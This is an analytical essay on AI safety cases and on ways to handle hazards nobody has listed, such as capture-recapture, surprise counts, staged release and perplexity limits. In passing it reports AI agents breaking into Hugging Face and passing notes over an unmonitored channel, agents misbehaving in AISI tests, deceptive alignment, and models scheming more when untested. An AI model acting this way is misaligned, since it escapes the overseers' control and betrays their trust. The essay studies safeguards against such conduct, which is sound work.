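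STPA's four categories of unsafe command cover nearly every case with little overlap, but analysts still have to list the controllers, commands and channels themselves. OpenAI's agents left each other notes on a service that the company had provided for another purpose, and a diagram of the intended design would not have shown that channel. The results can also be hard to absorb. Barrett and colleagues cite an STPA analysis of a coding agent as an example of complexity that decision-makers might not be able to master themselves.

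*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the whole deployed system. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The top level is an ethical argument that the benefits, the risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Below it is an argument about the safety of the system in its actual setting, and below that is one about the AI model. Safety cases for frontier AI have mostly started instead from what the model can do.

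Widening the boundary of the analysis beyond the AI model can reveal more hazards, as an example from intensive care shows. Under the standard procedure, a nurse should have a written prescription before starting an infusion. In practice, the nurse may start without one because an emergency requires the drug at once, or because a busy doctor has said to start and will write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first could delay urgent treatment, even if its model never made a mistake. Testing the model alone could miss this hazard, because it comes from the way the staff work.

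Habli and colleagues also separate the main argument, which covers the listed hazardous scenarios, from a linked "confidence argument" that the list is complete. The confidence argument is based on how people generated, reviewed and updated the list, so a reviewer can criticise that process, for instance because no nurse took part.

The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this for every setting, but it knows its own offices, staff and computer systems, so it could begin with its internal use of the model. Much of the concern about misaligned models is also about internal use.

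### Estimating how many hazards are missing

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch have tags. The same method, capture-recapture, works with two independent lists of hazards. If n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of hazards on both, then:

Estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

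Suppose one team lists 20 hazards and another lists 15, with 10 in common. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, which suggests it found about two thirds of all hazards. If its 20 are two thirds of the total, there are about 30. The teams found 25 different hazards between them, so both missed about 5.

This assumes that a hazard one team has found is no more likely than any other to be on the other team's list, but some hazards are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 20 obvious hazards that each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones that each team has a 20% chance of finding. On average each team would list 22, with 17 in common, so the estimated total would be about 28. The teams would have found 27 between them and would conclude that they had missed one or two, when they had missed 13. Hazards that neither team could find don't affect the lists, so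 the estimate would be the same whether there were none or a hundred.

Small differences in how hazards are matched also affect the estimate. If the teams that found 20 and 15 hazards had 12 in common, the estimate would be 2 missing hazards, but with 8 in common it would be more than 10.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied the method to a real project. Two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle, and each kept its own hazard log. Independent safety auditors compared the logs halfway through the assessment phase, and a different auditor did so again at the end without seeing the earlier results:

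| | Halfway | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one contractor | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number that both missed | 11.5 | 0.9 |

(The halfway figures leave out optional features that the customer later dropped.)

By the end, each contractor seemed to have found about 85% to 88% of the hazards, and together they seemed to have missed only one. The true number missed is probably higher. Both teams worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and both used checklists, past experience and HAZOP, a method in which analysts apply guide words to a design to find ways it could deviate from what the designers intended. These similarities make it more likely that both teams missed the same hazards, though they also make the comparison between the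 contractors fairer. Caseley and colleagues, however, say that the similarities add to confidence in the results.

The estimated total fell by about 20 between the two comparisons. It seems unlikely that the equipment had 20 fewer hazards, and part of the drop may be due to how people grouped and matched them. For example, one contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals separately, while the other listed only "human error".

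The exercise was still useful. One contractor's log included excessive vibration and the other's included inadequate ventilation. Each hazard was missing from the competitor's log, although both look obvious in hindsight. The ministry told the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions. The auditor also compared how severe the contractors thought the 35 shared hazards were. They agreed on 23 (66%), but two hazards were rated negligible by one contractor and catastrophic by the other. Most of the disagreements had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. But comparing severity ratings could expose a hazard that a contractor had wrongly discounted, which a longer list of hazards would not do.

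Comparing hazard analyses with later accidents is a harder test. Caseley and colleagues cite experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP found 89% of the known hazards of the kind it is meant to find, but only 71% of those that appeared in accident reports. The two percentages have different denominators, so the gap between them doesn't precisely measure blind spots, but it is what one would expect if analysts tend to miss the same hazards. Even 71% may be an overestimate, since some hazards have not yet caused an accident. In one of Suokas's studies, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, and in another case the analysts missed over 40% of the hazards in one subsystem.

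Software inspection researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a document. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that the estimates can be far too high or far too low. Hazards are harder to define and match than defects in a document, so comparing two hazard lists is unlikely to give a more reliable estimate of how many were missed.

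Analysts can also record where they have not looked. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, held that they should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. The record gives the next reviewer a place to start, though it doesn't produce an estimate.

An AI developer could combine these ideas without much work. The defence contractors each spent about 350 hours on their initial hazard list, safety criteria and first safety case, which is very little compared with building a frontier model. Anthropic, for instance, could ask two outside teams to write down how a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe before they read its own list of eight pathways. At least one team should come from outside AI safety, perhaps from insider-risk or process-safety work, because AI safety researchers tend to read the same papers. Any serious pathway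 that the teams listed and the company had missed would prove its list incomplete. If the teams listed only the same eight, that would be encouraging but weaker evidence, since all three groups might have missed the same pathways.

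## Precautions that do not depend on a complete hazard list

No search for hazards guarantees a complete list, so a developer can commission several independent lists, compare them and still miss the hazard that matters. It therefore makes sense to add precautions that would help whatever the hazard turned out to be. A fire door slows a fire whether it starts in the wiring or the kitchen, but only if nobody has propped the door open. Similarly, AI precautions that don't require a complete hazard list each depend on some other assumption.

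### Conditions that void a safety case

A safety case can include validity conditions, which define when its conclusion stops holding. They start with the model, tools, users and period that the case covers, which Buhl and colleagues would put in the scope. They also include observations that would void the case early. For the company whose engineers check a coding model's changes, the case might cover one version of the model, two code repositories and 40 trained engineers until the end of June. It might lapse sooner if the company gave the model a new tool, or if engineers began approving long changes in under a minute.

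The condition about new tools doesn't require a theory of how a new tool could cause harm. The company tested the model without the tool, so once the tool is added, the evidence no longer describes the system in use. This approach relies on any increase in danger also changing something the company chose to record. For example, if the company recorded only the model's version number, engineers could stop reading changes altogether without voiding the safety case.

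OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". That documentation would leave out conditions nobody foresaw. An expiry date partly makes up for this, since it takes effect whether or not anyone foresaw a problem, but only if the people who renew the case examine it afresh.

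Someone also has to notice when a condition fails. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes linking the claims in a safety case to the test results and measurements behind them, so that software can do part of this work. When a result or measurement changes, the software flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether to revise the argument or change the system. The paper demonstrates the idea on Goemans and colleagues' cyberattack template. It also stresses that the first version of the argument still has to be right where the possible harm is severe, since a revision might come too late.

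The measurements in this scheme are safety performance indicators, an idea from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. An indicator combines a metric with a limit and belongs to a particular claim. If the metric goes over the limit, the developer has reason to think the claim is false. The coding company might use these:

| Claim | Indicator | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
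| Engineers read every change | Share of long changes that engineers approve within a minute | 1% |
| Few faults get past the engineers | Faults that appear after a change goes live | 2 per 1,000 changes |
| The payment system is reliable enough | Minutes of payment outage from any cause | 30 per month |

The last indicator is the most useful against unlisted hazards. If outages reach 90 minutes in a month while the other two indicators stay within their limits, either a limit is too loose or the outages had a cause that the argument doesn't cover, such as the model deleting files. The company can learn this without having thought of the cause beforehand.

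This works for short outages because they are fairly common and the company can tolerate a few. An indicator isn't useful for an event that should happen less than once in ten million years, so the developer has to track smaller failures instead and assume that they arise in the same ways as the large ones.

### Counting surprises

Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped write UL 4600, suggests tracking events that the designers did not anticipate, whether or not they caused harm. If these events become rarer, the product is probably maturing. If they become more frequent, the system may have become worse at handling new situations, or its environment may have changed.

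A simple formula turns such a record into a forecast. It comes from work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who faced a similar problem with rare events while trying to break the German Enigma code, as described in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). If N₁ is the number of kinds of event that have each occurred exactly once in T hours, then:

Chance that the next hour brings a new kind ≈ N₁ / T

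With four such kinds in 1,000 hours, the chance is about 0.4%, or roughly one new kind every ten days of continuous use.

To see why this works, suppose one kind of event happens at random, on average λ times an hour. The chance of seeing it exactly once in T hours is λT × e^(−λT). The chance of not seeing it in those T hours and then meeting it in the next one is about λ × e^(−λT), which is smaller by a factor of T. That factor is the same for every kind of event, however rare, so dividing the number of kinds seen once by T estimates the chance of meeting something new in the next hour. But four is a small count, and an average anywhere from about 1 to 10 could plausibly have produced it, so the range for that chance is about 0.1% to 1%.

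Capture-recapture estimates how many hazards are missing by comparing two hazard lists. The Good-Turing method estimates how soon one of the missing hazards will turn up, which is easier. This helps with a problem Koopman described in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). Developers of self-driving cars often drive until something fails, fix it and drive on. Koopman warned that this may never make a car safe enough if there are a very large number of very rare surprises.

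Two hypothetical cars each meet a dangerous surprise about once every 100 hours. The first car can meet ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 1,000 hours, while the second can meet 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in a million hours. The developers drive each car for 5,000 hours and then fix every kind they have seen. The first car now meets a surprise about once in 15,000 hours, but the second still meets one about every 100 hours because its developers have fixed only about 50 of the 10,000 kinds. Before the fixes, they would have recorded about 50 kinds that had occurred only once, compared with none or one for the first car, so they could have used the formula to foresee the problem.

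The formula assumes that each kind of event is as likely in the next hour as it was in the last 1,000, which isn't true when the model changes. If developers fix each problem the first time it appears, it can't happen again, but it still counts as a kind seen once and makes the estimate too high. If they replace the model or give it new tools, events that used to be impossible may become common, and the estimate will be too low. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, so a year-old record comes from much weaker models. The safest course is to start a new count with each new model, but then the developer has no estimate when the model is first used, which is when it most needs one.

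Running more copies doesn't solve this. A thousand copies of a model accumulate 1,000 hours of operation in one hour, but all within the same short period, perhaps on similar tasks and before any attacker has taken an interest.

People can also count only the surprises they notice. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* deals with situations that never came up in development, where the system's behavior changes while its data still look normal. Standard anomaly detectors look for unusual data, so they are poorly suited to finding these situations. Koopman's preferred remedy for self-driving cars, remote assistance from a human, has a related difficulty. He calls it "the unlikely hero" in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, but it works only if the car detects that it needs help.

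The estimate also doesn't distinguish trivial surprises from disastrous ones. At the National Academies workshop, Alon Orlitsky argued that such methods have worked for problems with many possible outcomes, but that prediction is impossible for events that either happen or do not, such as a nuclear event. A surprise rate is therefore better evidence of how well developers understand their system than of the chance of a catastrophe.

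### Margins and layered safeguards

A safety margin is the gap between what engineers expect a system to face and what it can withstand. Onagawa's higher ground would have helped against a tsunami from any source, including an earthquake that nobody had modelled. But a margin protects against an unlisted hazard only if the hazard acts through the quantity that has the margin, so high ground does not protect against a fire.

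OpenAI's framework includes two safety margins for capability tests. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated some models as over a danger threshold when it could not rule this out. These margins help when testers underestimate an ability, but not when nobody tests for it.

Capability margins also shrink over time. The length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If a dangerous ability grew at the same rate, a developer whose model was at a quarter of the danger level would have one at the danger level in about seven months.

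Precautions that limit damage can last longer than those that target particular causes. The coding company could keep daily copies of its payment system on machines the model can't reach, and practise restoring them within an hour. Outages would stay short whether the cause was a hidden fault, an honest mistake, a deleted file or something the company had not considered. This works only if the model can't in fact reach the copies and someone notices the damage before the company overwrites the last good copy. Backups also don't help customers whose records have leaked, since the company can't take the records back.

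Layered safeguards help against an unlisted hazard if at least one layer happens to stop it. Suppose three independent layers together miss 1 fault in 1,000 in tests. Against a hazard the designers never considered, each layer might miss half the time, and all three together would miss one time in eight. This is far worse than the test result, but still four times better than one layer alone. However, layers built from the same hazard list might all miss the hazard every time.

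Layers that work in different ways are therefore better. AISI's general security monitoring caught its misbehaving agents in July 2026, although nobody had built it for that test. Layers that work differently can still fail together if they share equipment or settings, as Anthropic found when one setting turned off both its biological filters and logs.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides safeguards between research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, models train without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A fast stop helps against any hazard, but staff must first recognise the hazard, and in July OpenAI took nine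 days to work out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. After a delay that long, it hardly matters whether stopping takes 35 seconds or an hour. The automatic stop is more important because it doesn't wait for someone to recognise the danger, though it reacts to only one type of event.

### Staged release and irreversible harm

A developer can also release a model in stages, so that fewer people are exposed when an unexpected problem first appears. Suppose the coding model causes some unforeseen trouble once in every 1,000 days of use by one engineer. The company gives it to five engineers for 20 working days, then to 50 for another 20, and then to 500. The chance of seeing the trouble is only about 10% in the first stage, but about 67% over the first two. If the company started with 500 engineers instead, it could expect about ten such events in the first 20 working days, unless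 it halted the release after the first event.

Staged release assumes that early users resemble later ones and that problems appear quickly, but an attacker or a scheming model may wait for wider access. The company must also be able to return to an earlier stage, which is impossible once a model's weights are public.

OpenAI has applied the same idea to training. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.) The company had also paused this kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Small runs are good evidence only if large ones behave similarly. OpenAI has reason to doubt this, since it attributes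 the difficulty of writing rigorous AI safety cases to "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

Staged release and surprise counts both rely on learning from experience, so they offer little protection against irreversible harm. A developer that stops after the first harmful event will have at most about one such event, plus any that happen before it can react. That is a great improvement on ten payment outages, but the rule doesn't make the first event less likely, and stopping afterwards achieves very little if that event is an irreversible catastrophe.

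Experience can still help if smaller events of the same kind come first and someone takes them seriously. The AI incidents of 2026 may have been such warnings. Developers can't assume that every catastrophe will follow a warning, so they need precautions against irreversible harm that work the first time, such as withholding access to a model or not training it. Another option is to make more kinds of harm reversible. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (IT之家, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that training teams be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence. Tracing helps with contaminated training data but not with anything the model has already done outside the company.

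### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Those guidelines apply to a stage that most AI safety cases have ignored. OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A case written only for release would have come too late for the Hugging Face breach, most of which involved a research model that the company never meant to release.

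OpenAI's safety guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague who did not write the safety argument should write a "dissent report" on its weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the training run.

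Some of these measures still depend on a list of hazards. OpenAI wants monitoring that catches nearly all misbehaviour of *known* types, which may miss a new type. Others are more general. The company should have a plan ready to halt every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety argument. This validity condition is broad enough that nobody needs to know in advance what the problem will be. Staff should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, testing and internal use, so that investigators can later look for things that nobody thought to monitor.

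Training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would deal with an absent or overloaded responder, but it probably would not have helped at OpenAI on 27 June, when responders looked into an alert and advised that the run could continue. The dissent report might have helped more if its author had questioned how responders would judge such an alert.

After a serious incident, OpenAI wants investigators to find the root cause by experiment. They might remove one part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears, or rerun the model from the same point to see how often the behaviour recurs. The company should then publish the findings and tell any affected outsiders as soon as possible. Such an investigation can add a missing hazard to the list, and may reveal others with the same cause. However, it begins only after something has gone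 wrong and someone has noticed.

A dissent report is also less useful when its author is less free to disagree. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings were not about speaking out. Even if that is true, the dismissals could have made people who might have to write a dissent report more cautious.

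### Perplexity as a trigger

A developer could also require stronger safeguards whenever its models become more capable in general, without naming the danger it expects. It would then need a measure of general capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one in November. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, before reinforcement learning begins:

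Loss = −(average of log p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that came next

Perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measures loss, where lower is better, on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 at the point where models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among, fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

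Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

A limit on how far a model's loss may fall could apply before anyone has identified what a stronger model might do wrong. It assumes that danger grows as loss falls, and nobody has shown at what loss a given danger begins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That is a reason to set limits early, though it also casts doubt on whether anyone can set them in the right place.

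Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them. Loss misses everything that a model gains from reinforcement learning. A company can change a model's loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

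The first objection has good evidence behind it. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal index of capability:

| Model | Approximate loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 are more capable. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they were released almost three years apart. A limit based only on loss would have required hardly any new safeguards in that time, even though OpenAI's models became far more capable.

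This is a strong argument against using loss as the only trigger, but Pachocki had asked for other measurements as well. If a company had to add safeguards when *any* of several measures crossed its limit, it would matter less that loss misses one kind of progress, though the company would get more false alarms. Kaplan's third objection is harder to answer this way unless one of the other measures captures reinforcement learning well.

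A common limit would also be hard to check. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. A public test text would allow a direct comparison, but companies could train on it, deliberately or not. An independent body could instead keep a text secret and run the test itself. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's essays mentions outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggests embedding outside evaluators in the companies.

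Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two concern dangers that companies have already named, as does Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A test for a named danger can be more precise than a general measure such as loss, but only a general measure has much chance of triggering safeguards against a danger that nobody has named.

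## Whether safety cases reveal uncertainty or hide it

A safety case can't directly address a danger that nobody has identified, and researchers disagree about whether writing a safety case makes this kind of ignorance easier to see or easier to overlook. Supporters say outsiders can criticise only the reasoning they can read. Critics reply that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to convince themselves.

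### Why a weak safety case might be better than none

AISI and Buhl and colleagues both defend safety cases along roughly these lines:

1. A developer that releases a model has judged it safe enough, even if nobody wrote down why.
2. That judgement depends on assumptions.
3. People find mistakes more easily in assumptions they can read.
4. Someone outside the team reads them, and the developer responds to the criticism.
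5. So even a weak safety case is better than an unstated judgement.

Buhl and colleagues discuss safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies describe how they will handle severe risks. These policies tend to assume that a model below certain capability thresholds poses no unacceptable risk. A safety case has to defend that assumption as well as report that the model is below the thresholds. If a safeguard later stops working, readers of the safety case can see which conclusions depended on it.

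AISI lists several questions on which researchers disagree widely, such as whether capable models will try to subvert safety techniques. Because of this disagreement, it wants to publish sketches of safety cases early so that others can find flaws in them. It wants the sketches to be detailed even where that requires guessing, because a detailed argument about part of the problem is easier to check than a vague one about all of it. AISI did not expect its 2024 sketches to justify high confidence.

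Writing a safety case may also help the writer think more clearly. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a collection of experts' views, Joshua Clymer says most of the value will come from this. Clymer gives the example of a model that very occasionally turns hostile to people and then shares the argument that persuaded it with its other copies. Tests might never show this, but thinking about how to rule it out led Clymer to conclude that developers may need a mix of models that don't share the same flaws.

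The fourth step is the weakest. Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming got a careful outside review, but the review took about four person-months, and few companies are trying to publish safety cases.

### The confirmation bias objection

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer behind STPA, set out the best-known objection in 2011, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Pieced together from other engineers' accounts of it, the argument is:

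1. The authors of a safety case have the job of showing that the system is safe.
2. People with a conclusion to defend look for evidence that supports it.
3. A reviewer who starts from the authors' argument tends to adopt their outlook instead of challenging it.
4. So people become more confident in the system than the evidence justifies.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes how closely Leveson's criticisms match those in the Nimrod inquiry. The third step comes from Andrew Rae's summary in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. It is the most important step because biased authors do much less damage if the reviewer is unbiased.

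An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the reviewer. Suppose 10% of the models that companies want to release are unsafe, and that a motivated team can write a convincing safety case for 95% of the safe models and 80% of the unsafe ones. A convincing case then lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only from 10% to about 8.6%. If an independent reviewer rejects 75% of the convincing cases for unsafe models and 20% of those for safe ones, the chance falls to about 2.8% for the models that pass. If the reviewer shares the team's outlook and rejects only 10% of the cases for unsafe models and 5% of those for safe ones, the chance is still about 8.1%.

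Several engineers doubted that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. On the mailing list, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who check aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf don't suffer from the same bias. A participant in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment in both civil aviation and safety-case proceedings, and had seen no systematic bias in how people assessed them. These are personal impressions, and the 737 MAX later gave reason to doubt that aviation is free of the problem. But it also supports the defenders of safety cases, because it suggests that other forms of certification can let a convenient assumption through too.

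*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. This is a reason to distrust the conclusion of any single case, but it doesn't show that a developer would be less biased without one.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They dismiss some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. In frontier AI, however, engineers have mostly done this so far, which gives them a stronger motive to find the evidence sufficient.

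Writing a safety case can also displace more useful work. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it so.

### Threats that nobody understands yet

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who don't claim to speak for the whole organisation, have made a similar complaint about company frameworks. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, compares AI development to walking into a minefield, where you have to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid stepping on the ones you can't detect yet. The paper reviews frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. Of these three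 tasks, most frameworks at least attempted the first, but the third was "largely absent".

Anthropic's policy at the time required a compelling case that the company had not left out any threat model carrying substantial risk. Yet Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of the policy's commitments, on the grounds that it was not yet well enough understood. Collman and colleagues object that a poor understanding of a risk is no reason to think it is small. The omission would have been justified if Anthropic had good grounds for putting the risk below a stated figure, but it gave no figure.

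Collman and colleagues also reprint sentences from the frameworks and insert the words they think are missing. For instance, Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case for each critical capability level that a model has reached. They change this to each level that "we believe" the model has reached. The change matters because if the tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody has to write the safety case in which someone would have questioned the tests.

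Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the chance that they will fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, fail to detect it or fail to find an adequate safeguard, and then to estimate the risk that remains. Probably the best objection is that such numbers would suggest a rigour that doesn't exist, which is the reason Goemans and colleagues gave for not quantifying cyber risk. Collman and colleagues answer that even a guess gives other people something to criticise. This is a good answer if the developer publishes the guess with its reasons and a wide range, but a poor one if readers remember only the number.

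Their review also predates Anthropic's August 2026 report. Critics quickly found the weak point in the report's argument about unlisted pathways because Anthropic had written the argument down, and to that extent the report supports AISI's side of the dispute. Collman and colleagues would probably not be reassured. They think that superintelligent AI built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, and that an honest estimate of total risk would show continued scaling to be reckless.

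### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern the process, with equal weight for each of these four areas. Two researchers each scored part of the criteria from 0% to 100%, and two others checked the results for consistency.

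Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%. Several of the lowest results concern what companies don't know:

| What the criterion asks for | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A process for discovering new kinds of risk | All twelve scored 10% or less |
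| Monitoring for new risks after release | Nine scored 10% or less |
| The assumptions that measures against loss of control depend on | Google DeepMind scored 50%; ten scored 10% or less |
| A justification that thresholds and safeguards keep the remaining risk tolerable | Google DeepMind scored 50%; six scored 10% or less |

Google DeepMind scored 50% on assumptions for acknowledging that the measures depend on assumptions, for example about what a model is inclined to do. It did not set out the assumptions behind each measure.

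These scores measure what companies wrote in their policies. A company may do more than it commits to, or less, and a well-documented process can still be bad. The results also depend on the method. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but another assessment, which looked at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Anthropic has replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored.

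Frameworks also differ from safety cases. Google DeepMind stated many more assumptions in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro than in its framework. The scores are therefore better evidence that company policies leave assumptions unstated than that safety cases hide them. They also give some support to the view that companies need a document that requires them to state their assumptions.

### What safety engineers think is missing

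Feakins and colleagues agree with much of the criticism but attribute the problems to how AI researchers have used the method. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, but that comparison doesn't support safety cases that leave out the techniques those industries rely on. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written only to confirm a decision.

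One missing technique is a consistent way to decide what counts as a hazard. Some AI safety cases cover only catastrophes, such as harms that kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal, a well-established hazard, becomes relevant only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides. They also want developers to try to remove each hazard before managing it, keep a log, and name a "risk owner" who accepts any remaining risk.

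They illustrate this with a sketch of a safety case whose top-level goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the other is a model with capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each control needs its own evidence.

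In their example, the weapons risk comes from relevant information in the training data. The data are too vast for developers to remove all of it. Developers can train the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, but this works imperfectly, so they add training in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users more.

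This is clearer than a report of test results alone, because a reader can see why each safeguard is there and what it fails to do. But covering two hazards isn't enough to support a goal about catastrophic impact in general. Feakins and colleagues chose them as examples, and a real case would need an argument that no other hazard matters. Their evidence also comes from published research on various models, so it can't show that any particular system is safe.

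The treatment of residual risk is harder to transfer to deceptive models. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. Accepting it is reasonable for a radiation leak, whose size doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it. But a model that recognises tests could scheme more often outside them, so the developer might be accepting a much larger risk than 1%.

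### Models beyond the tested frontier

Buck Shlegeris, who researches ways to control untrustworthy models, doubts that older industries are a good guide to AI safety cases. In *Buck's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, Shlegeris argues that the risks AI companies want to address with safety cases are fundamentally adversarial, because an AI or a person may be trying to defeat the safeguards. Attempts to adapt safety cases to adversaries exist but seem experimental.

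One commenter replied that the method doesn't depend on the analogy, because companies that had to show their risks were acceptably low would have a reason to pay for safety research. Another, Adam Scholl, argued that developers lack the skill to prevent AI systems from becoming adversaries, and that alignment research exists to give them that skill. Shlegeris conceded to Scholl that a safety case might in theory avoid treating the AI as an adversary.

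In that discussion, a commenter called William_S raises a further doubt about systems more capable than any yet tested. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. William_S thinks most of the remaining risk was that they had made a mistake, and that no AI safety case is likely to be as reliable as their calculation. If so, a safety case alone may never show that the chance of disaster is low enough to justify launching a system beyond the frontier where dangerous capabilities have appeared. William_S cites Ord and colleagues in support.

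William_S expects companies to also weigh the supposed benefits of launching, such as helping the "good guys" win a race. A careful argument about those benefits would at least be better than a chief executive's feeling that the company has done enough. Shlegeris agrees that such a feeling is not an acceptable basis for launching, but thinks companies would probably launch even with a chance of disaster above 5%, and that extreme outside pressure could sometimes make this the right choice.

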